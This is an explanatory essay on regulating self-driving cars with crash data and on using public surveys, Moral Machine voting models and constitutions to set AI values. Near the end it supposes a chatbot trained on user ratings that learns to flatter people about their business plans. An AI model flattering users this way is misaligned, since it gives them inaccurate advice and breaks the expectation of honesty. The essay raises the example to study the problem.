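By 2026 regulators no longer had to rely on invented numbers. Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*, reports that Waymo's driverless cars had covered 271 million miles with 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. This 82% reduction implies about 185 crashes instead of 1,026, so the cars prevented about three injury crashes per million miles. At that rate, if a city's rules kept the cars from driving another 100 million miles a year, there would be about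 310 more injury crashes a year.

An independent study of about 50 million miles also found a large difference, with 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo's cars and 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, objects that data on automated vehicles are much harder to sort through than data on human drivers. But even if Waymo's cars had been in twice as many injury crashes as the 82% figure implies, the reduction would still be 64%.

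Deaths are harder to measure because they are rare. Shariff and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take billions of miles of driving to establish how safe automated cars are. Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026) gives the nearest available substitute, serious crashes, and Waymo's figure also favors automated cars.

California nevertheless barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November 2026. Sataua (2026) reports in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* that several cars had driven into a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries, but it paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. Its cars continued to give more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

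*How can we know a self-driving car is safe?* (2021), based on 50 interviews with people who develop or study the cars, draws a distinction that helps reconcile the ban with the crash figures. The "safety-in-numbers" approach offers statistics as proof that the technology is safe, while "safety-by-design" starts from the difficulty of assuring safety. A fleet can have an excellent average record and still share a fault that makes every car misread the same kind of roadworks. The 271 million miles are therefore little evidence of how the cars would handle a rare situation that could kill several workers at once.

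The ban was also a response to what the cars had done, not to a survey of how people felt about them, and it applied only to the roads in question. The harm it causes depends on how long it lasts. If it moved a million miles of travel a week to human drivers for ten weeks, the overall Waymo figures would imply about 31 extra injury crashes. The true number would probably be lower, because freeways have fewer crashes per mile than city streets. That risk may be reasonable while a dangerous fault is being fixed, but the ban becomes harder to defend if it continues afterward.

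### Rules in Germany and Britain

In 2017, Germany's ethics commission tied the introduction of automated cars to evidence that they cause less harm than human drivers. Crash data can show whether a car meets this condition, whatever people believe about its safety.

The other rule prohibited cars from choosing victims by personal features such as age or sex when an accident is unavoidable. Crash data could not show that this rule is mistaken, because a car that ignores age may kill different people than one that spares the young, but it doesn't kill more. The commission based the rule on human dignity, and a 2021 German law made the ban on weighing personal features binding for driverless cars.

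The rule is less unpopular than the Moral Machine results suggest. In Bigman and Gray's later study of self-driving cars, most people chose to treat children and the elderly equally when they had that option. Paulo and colleagues point out that 61% chose equal treatment even when the option was worded less attractively. The commission would have been entitled to overrule a majority on a question of equal rights, but it may not have needed to.

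Paulo and colleagues add that "equal treatment" could mean ignoring personal features or choosing at random. Some respondents may have accepted one but not the other, since a random choice would sometimes kill the larger group. A government that wants to claim public support for its rule would need to survey people about the rule it has written. It should also explain that a car may still slow down near a child because children are more likely to run into the road, not because their lives are valued more highly.

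Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a stricter safety standard than Germany's commission did. It requires ministers to write safety principles under which automated cars should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and should make the roads safer overall. Research on public attitudes seems to have had little direct influence on this wording, which closely follows the test British law already used for careless driving. The Act requires ministers to consult organisations that represent industry, road users and road safety, but not a sample of the public.

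In the example of the ten drivers, a car with 1.9 accidents would pass a test based on the average driver, while the British standard would allow no more than one. Careful drivers who switched would therefore not be worse off. The British standard thus answers the reasonable part of their objection to cars that are only slightly safer than average, without giving in to people who merely think they are careful. But a car that meets this standard is 50% safer than average, so in the earlier timetable Britain would have to wait until the fifth year, and 4,000 people would die in the meantime.

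The standard is also harder to apply. Crash statistics cover drunk and distracted drivers as well as careful ones, so regulators would have to estimate how often the careful ones crash.

### Objections that facts can and cannot answer

Some people object to automated cars because they predict that the cars will kill more people than human drivers do. If the prediction is wrong, they should drop that objection. A majority's mistaken belief that a safe technology is dangerous is not a reason for a regulator to ban it permanently, though the regulator may have to go slowly while people learn the facts.

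Other objections would remain even if everyone agreed about the risks. A prisoner might want a person to decide on parole because only a person can understand remorse. In *'That's just weird'*, an interview study, some experts, who already understood the technology, objected to automated cars making life-and-death decisions because the cars lack "gut feeling, emotion or empathy". Residents might object that nobody asked them before a company began testing cars on their streets. Better crash figures would not resolve that complaint, but a public vote or a right to refuse might.

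An experiment could help separate the two kinds of objection. Researchers would show a randomly chosen half of the respondents a car's crash record, then ask everyone how dangerous they think the car is and whether the law should allow it. If those who saw the record think the car is safer and are more willing to allow it, their objection was at least partly factual. If they think it is safer but still want it banned, they probably have another reason. If the record doesn't change their beliefs about safety, they may not trust whoever produced it, in which case an independent audit would be more useful than more advertising.

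Bigman and Gray's surgery study fits this scheme imperfectly. The 28% who kept the doctor may have thought that only a human should decide, or may not have believed that the computer succeeded 95% of the time. The researchers didn't ask why, so the result doesn't show that all of them objected on principle.

Some preferences fall between the two kinds. Shariff and colleagues describe an experiment in which people chose between two vaccines. One had a 2% chance of not working, and the other had a 1% chance of not working and a 0.01% chance of causing harm itself. Participants chose the first, although the second carried about half the total risk. They knew the numbers, so more information would not have changed their choice. They seem to have minded being harmed by something meant to protect them, and people may feel the same about a car sold as safer than a human driver.

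How far a regulator should accommodate such preferences depends mainly on who bears the risk. A patient who would rather have the doctor decide accepts a risk to their own health, and a hospital can often respect that choice. A majority that bans automated cars because it dislikes the idea also imposes a risk on people who would have used them, and on pedestrians and cyclists. Loupia reports that Waymo's advantage over human drivers is even larger for those two groups. They don't choose which cars they meet, so a regulator who takes consent seriously should ask them as well as the passengers.

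## Surveys and the values AI systems are trained on

A deployment norm settles whether a machine may operate, but developers can also use survey answers to decide what it does once it is running. A judge or regulator reading a survey can notice a bad question and discount the answers, whereas a system trained on the same answers applies them in every new case.

### A vote among models of voters

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, built a working decision procedure from 18,254,285 choices made by 1,303,778 visitors to the Moral Machine website. They reasoned that ethicists may never agree on the principles a self-driving car should follow, so a car could follow society's combined opinion instead.

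They began by fitting a separate model to each visitor. Every outcome becomes a list of 23 numbers, x, which records things like how many characters of each type are involved and whether they are passengers. The visitor's model is a list of weights, β, one for each number. The probability that the visitor prefers outcome x to outcome z is:

P(x preferred to z) = Φ(β · (x − z))

The part in brackets is the difference between the two outcomes' scores, and Φ turns it into a probability. A difference of 0 gives 50%, 1 gives 84%, and 2 gives 98%.

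The researchers then averaged the 1.3 million lists of weights into one, because running 1.3 million models would take too long in an emergency. In a new dilemma, the car would score each option with the averaged weights and choose the one with the highest score.

To test whether averaging the individual models could replace a vote among them, the researchers compared the two methods' choices. The choices matched in 98.2% of dilemmas with two options and 95.1% of those with ten. Averaging therefore gives nearly the same results as a vote, but the test can't show whether the individual models describe Moral Machine visitors well or whether the choices are right. With simulated voters, the system found the correct winner 84% of the time after 30 comparisons per voter and 92% after 100, whereas Moral Machine visitors made about 14 each.

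Noothigattu and colleagues accept that visitors may have been poorly informed, and they ask whether sex and profession should count at all. They would use the vote only if technical measures could not avoid the crash and no legal rule settled the matter.

Some of the team also worked on a more promising application with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that distributes donated food. The voters were a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and employees. Many answered up to 100 questions, and the fitted models predicted their choices about 90% of the time. Unlike most Moral Machine players, these voters knew the problem and were affected by the results.

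### How averaging treats a minority

Suppose three voters score the groups a car could save. All of them give 10 points for each life, so they agree that the car should save the larger group. They disagree about groups of equal size:

| Voter | Points per life | Extra points if the group is on foot |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | +3 |
| Ben | 10 | +3 |
| Cem | 10 | −3 |
| Average | 10 | +1 |

The averaged model saves the pedestrians whenever the numbers are equal. Cem is one of the three voters, but he gets his way in none of 300 such dilemmas. If the car copied a randomly chosen voter each time, Cem would get his way in about 100 of them.

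Averaging can also override the majority. If Cem's −3 were −7, the average would be about −0.3, and the car would save the passengers every time. In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) rule this out by scaling every voter's weights to the same overall size. They then study a population split into a majority and a minority, where everyone within each group agrees.

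Each group's weights can be drawn as an arrow. The groups disagree in a share of cases equal to the angle between their arrows divided by 180 degrees. The averaged arrow lies between them, closer to the majority's, and the minority wins more disputes the further the average swings towards it. For a minority of 30%, the geometry gives these results when everyone answers honestly:

| Cases on which the groups agree | Disputed cases the minority wins |
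|---|---|
| 83% | 29.6% |
| 50% | 25.8% |
| 17% | 12.5% |
| 0% | 0% |

The minority always gets less than its 30%, and it does worst when it disagrees most.

Dishonest answers can further reduce the minority's influence. If the minority pulls the average towards protecting passengers, the majority can overstate its concern for pedestrians until the average matches its true view. Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority wins every dispute whenever the two groups reach a point where neither gains by changing its answers. Visitors playing an online game had little reason to answer strategically, but carmakers and campaign groups would have plenty if the answers were going to be used to program real cars.

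Copying a random voter would give the minority its 30% and remove the incentive to lie. Economists have mostly found this unattractive because it leaves too much to chance and ignores everyone except the person drawn. Using the median weight for each feature makes it pointless for one person to exaggerate, but the majority wins every dispute even when everyone is honest.

Losing a vote isn't unfair in itself, but in ordinary politics people who lose on one issue can win on another or persuade others before the next election. Under a fixed average, Cem loses the same dispute in every car until somebody retrains the model, and he has nobody to argue with. Feffer and colleagues therefore doubt that a better formula would be enough, and want people with conflicting values to have ways to debate those values.

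### Unstable answers in a fitted model

A model fitted to answers from one session can't separate passing moods from lasting values. In the kidney study, models of the same person from different sessions agreed on about 80% of possible pairs of patients. To check how much of the disagreement came from having few answers to learn from, Boerstler and colleagues simulated respondents who always followed a fixed rule and fitted models to their answers in the same way. Those models agreed about 89% of the time. So roughly 11 of the 20 percentage points of disagreement would arise even with perfectly consistent people, and the other nine seem to come from people changing how they decide.

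Collecting more answers helps reduce the 11 points, but the rest is harder to remove. To find where a person's preference switches from one patient to the other, a researcher needs answers about patients the person ranks almost equally, and those answers are the least stable.

Noothigattu and colleagues' system also gives people less influence when their answers are inconsistent. Under its formula, someone who chooses the same option 99% of the time has a score difference of about 2.3 between the two options, while someone who chooses it 86% of the time has a difference of about 1.1. When the system averages their weights, the more consistent person has more than twice the influence. This is reasonable if people waver because they hardly care which option wins. But the system also reduces the influence of people who waver because they are tired, and increases that of people who apply a prejudice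 without exception. Scaling everyone's weights to the same size, as Feffer and colleagues do, removes most of the advantage of being consistent.

### The Moral Machine as a yardstick

Researchers have also used the Moral Machine to grade language models. In January 2026, Takemoto reported results for models with 0.27 billion to 1,000 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Each model judged 5,000 or 10,000 dilemmas, and Takemoto calculated its distance from the human averages as the square root of the sum of the nine squared differences in AMCE.

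Larger models were closer to the human averages. A model with ten times as many parameters was about 21% closer, so halving the distance would take roughly a thousand times as many parameters. Models that reason at length before answering were also closer, and the difference was greater among small models. Newer models were no closer than older ones of the same size and type, although nearly all the models came out in 2024 or 2025.

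A smaller distance probably does not make a model better. To match the human AMCE of 0.49 for age, a model has to spare the older group in about a quarter of age dilemmas. A model that always spared the younger group, as the majority prefers, would have an AMCE of 1 and differ from the human figure by 0.51. A model that ignored age, as German law requires of driverless cars, would differ by 0.49. The distance measure therefore penalizes always following the majority on age almost the same as never considering age.

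Adding up differences across nine features can hide how a model differs from people on each one. A model that matched people perfectly on everything except age, which it ignored, would have a distance of 0.49. A model that was off by 0.15 on all nine features would have a distance of 0.45 and count as better aligned, even if it favoured executives over homeless people more strongly than visitors did. On social status, a model could also move away from the human average while moving closer to the equal treatment that visitors most often chose on the sliders.

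The distance also depends on how researchers prompt the model. Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Persona-Dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment*, tested three older models with and without a line telling them what sort of person to be. Without it, OpenAI's GPT-4o was at a distance of 0.85 from people in general. When told to be a progressive person, it was at 1.16 from progressive visitors, 36% further. It began to favour people of low status over people of high status, although human progressives and conservatives gave similar answers. One sentence of instructions moved the model by more than Takemoto would expect from a tenfold change in size.

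*Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence* (2018) makes a more basic objection, that people may behave unethically, so a system that imitates them can copy their faults. Takemoto describes the human averages as the preferences of a mostly Western group rather than a universal standard, and notes that nobody has yet checked whether models closer to those averages make better judgments in practice.

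The nine separate figures are more useful than the total. If a model starts sparing pets over people, as some of Kim and colleagues' models tended to do under certain personas, its developers should find out why. They can treat that as a warning without believing that the average visitor is right about everything.

### Different standards for people and machines

Even a perfect survey may not tell developers which values to give an AI system, because people can want a machine and a person to act differently in the same situation. The philosophers Markus Kneer and Juri Viehoff (2025) call this difference a value fork. When there is one, developers who want a system to share "human values" have to choose between the standard people set for one another and the one they set for machines.

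For a 2026 paper summarised by the University of Hong Kong, Benjamin Chen and Xinyu Xie gave 1,002 American adults a runaway mine train dilemma to test whether people judge a machine differently when reminded that humans programmed it, and whether they judge the programmers differently again. The results suggest that people may apply different standards to a person at the scene, a machine at the scene and the people who designed the machine. Making the human role visible seemed to make respondents stricter about what was morally allowed.

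Suppose most people think a robot should divert the train, but also think it would be wrong for an engineer to program a robot to sacrifice someone. No robot can satisfy both views, since a robot that diverts the train does so because of how somebody built it.

Which judgment a developer should copy depends on the purpose of the survey. A company that wants to predict public anger should ask about both the machine and the company. A company looking for evidence about right and wrong has to ask why people judge humans and machines differently. If people excuse a human's inaction because they can imagine how hard the decision was, as Malle suggests, that is a reason to blame the human less. It doesn't make inaction the better choice, so a designer shouldn't program a robot to copy it. In other cases the difference may be relevant, because a programmer chooses in advance for thousands of situations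 and people may reasonably hold that choice to a stricter standard.

The Moral Machine is also an odd test for language models, because its visitors said what a car should do, while most of the writing that language models learn from is about what people should do. A model could score badly because it had accurately learned the standards people apply to each other.

A company that picks the wrong standard for its AI system may also damage trust in its competitors' systems. *The AI Double Standard* (2024) reports that after one AI system behaved immorally, people thought worse of AI systems in general. When one human assistant did so, they thought worse of human assistants but not of all humans. The company has little financial reason to take the damage to its competitors into account.

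### What AI developers have done

The best-known company experiments have asked people about rules for chatbots, not about crashes. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to help write a chatbot's constitution, a list of principles it is trained to follow. Participants could vote on other people's statements and add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, about 34 votes per person, so a typical participant voted on only 3% of the statements.

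The software sorted participants into two groups with different opinions, and Anthropic kept statements that had support in both. This protected the smaller group from being outvoted as Cem was, but it also removed some of the hardest questions. The groups disagreed about a statement that AI should put the needs of marginalised communities first and another that it should put individual liberty ahead of collective welfare, so Anthropic dropped both.

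About half the ideas in the resulting constitution overlapped with those in the one Anthropic had written. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and impartiality, and on making the chatbot accessible to people with disabilities. Anthropic trained one small model on each constitution. The two models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and people found them equally helpful and harmless. The public's model showed less social bias on a standard test. The experiment didn't show which principles caused the difference, and some of it could be due to chance, since there was only one model per constitution.

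Anthropic kept its own constitution rather than adopting the public's, but in 2024 it added a principle about respecting disability rights, which it credited to the experiment.

In 2025, OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people around the world to rank possible responses to difficult prompts, and compared their rankings with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. Staff used the disagreements to propose changes to the Spec, and OpenAI adopted some and put off others. It rejected a proposal to let its models write political material tailored to particular people, because of the risk of mass political targeting.

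That rejection may well have been wise, but it also shows that the company treated the public's answers as advice, as Anthropic had. Anthropic struck much the same balance in January 2026, when it published a long new constitution for its Claude models. Its staff wrote the document and took comments from outside experts, but did not put it to a public vote.

Surveys of this size can reveal objections that a company's staff overlooked, as the accessibility principle shows. They provide less support for the claim that a model has "the public's values". A thousand Americans don't represent users in India, and a worldwide sample of a thousand includes few people from each country. Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov go further in MINT's *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment*, arguing that where reasonable people disagree about morality, neither crowdsourcing, training on human feedback,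 nor a written constitution gives enough reason to think a system's controversial answers are correct or makes them politically legitimate.

### Asking what people would accept

A survey could ask which rules people would accept, rather than which they like best. Cem would rather save the passengers, but he might accept a rule that saves the pedestrians. Someone else with the same weights may find that rule intolerable, and the averaged model doesn't capture this difference.

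*Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to combine such answers. Each person rates the options and marks which ones they find acceptable. The procedure returns every option that society can be said to consent to, which might be all of them or none. Dong and colleagues give three reasons to exclude an option: too few people accept it, it disproportionately burdens a minority, or a clearly better option exists. Somebody else then chooses among the remaining options.

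Their main proposal, the Approval-Weighted Veto Core, handles the first two together. A group can block an option if all its members find it unacceptable and they agree that enough of the other options are better. How many is enough depends on the size of the group compared with the number of people who accept the option:

Group can block the option if (objectors ÷ accepters) > 1 − (share of options that all the objectors prefer)

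Suppose 25 of 100 people object to an option and 75 accept it. The ratio of objectors to accepters is one-third, so to block the option, the objectors must agree that more than two-thirds of the options are better. With ten options, they can block their three least favourite. If more than half of the people object, the ratio is above 1 and they can always block the option. To handle clearly better alternatives, Dong and colleagues add another filter, which keeps only unanimously accepted options whenever there are any.

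They compared several rules on existing data. In one dataset, people had ranked four AI responses to each of 319 ethical prompts and could mark responses as unacceptable. In 50 of the 319 cases, simple majority approval let through a response that a minority should have been able to block. In 52 cases, a rule that protected only minorities let through a response that lacked majority approval. The combined rule avoided both faults, as it is mathematically guaranteed to do.

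The researchers also used data on kidney allocation and from the Moral Machine, but those tests provide less evidence about consent. They inferred which options people would accept from the preferences people had expressed, for instance by counting any patient with a positive score as acceptable. Somebody who gives a patient a low score might still accept a policy that sometimes favours that patient, so a proper test would require asking people what they would accept.

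Whoever writes the list of options also has a good deal of power. In the example with ten options, the 25 objectors can block three, so if a developer lists four slightly different versions of the policy the objectors hate most, one will survive. The procedure assumes that people answer honestly, but a group might call a tolerable option unacceptable to block it. Dong and colleagues leave that problem for future work.

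Still, for some moral questions it is better to ask people what they would accept than what they prefer. Forced choices can make a slight preference, such as the one for saving women, look like a demand, and asking which rules are acceptable would make that mistake less likely. Developers could also choose among the acceptable rules, which is an advantage if they know more about what works and a weakness if they choose whatever is cheapest.

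### Are preferences the right target?

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2024) argues that AI systems shouldn't aim to satisfy human preferences at all. A preference records which option a person picks but not why. People may also have values that can't be weighed on one scale, so a list of weights like Ana's can misdescribe those values even if it predicts people's choices.

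Suppose people show a chatbot their business plans and rate its feedback. Many might give higher ratings to flattery than to an accurate warning, and a system trained on those ratings would learn to flatter. The same people might agree that an adviser should be honest. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose training the system on standards that suit its role, such as those of a good assistant, and having the people affected negotiate and agree on them.

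This objection is strong against the averaged Moral Machine model, whose only input was people's clicks. It is weaker against Anthropic's experiment, where people voted on general principles and could write new ones. Even there, a vote for "be impartial" doesn't include the voter's reasons or settle what impartiality requires in a difficult case.

If the public has no part in writing the standards for an AI assistant's role, the developer's staff will decide what a good assistant does, and they have commercial interests as well as their own moral views. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject the idea that adding up preferences is enough, but their own proposal still requires agreement among the people affected. A survey can at least show developers, and everyone else if it is published, where the developers' standards differ from what many people want.

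How much this limits a developer depends on what it commits to beforehand. OpenAI published its reasons for rejecting the proposal on political material, so outsiders can judge them. But a company that chooses the questions, the participants and the changes it will consider can usually avoid an unwelcome answer. This would be harder if an independent body ran the survey and the company had promised to publish the results and justify rejecting any majority view.
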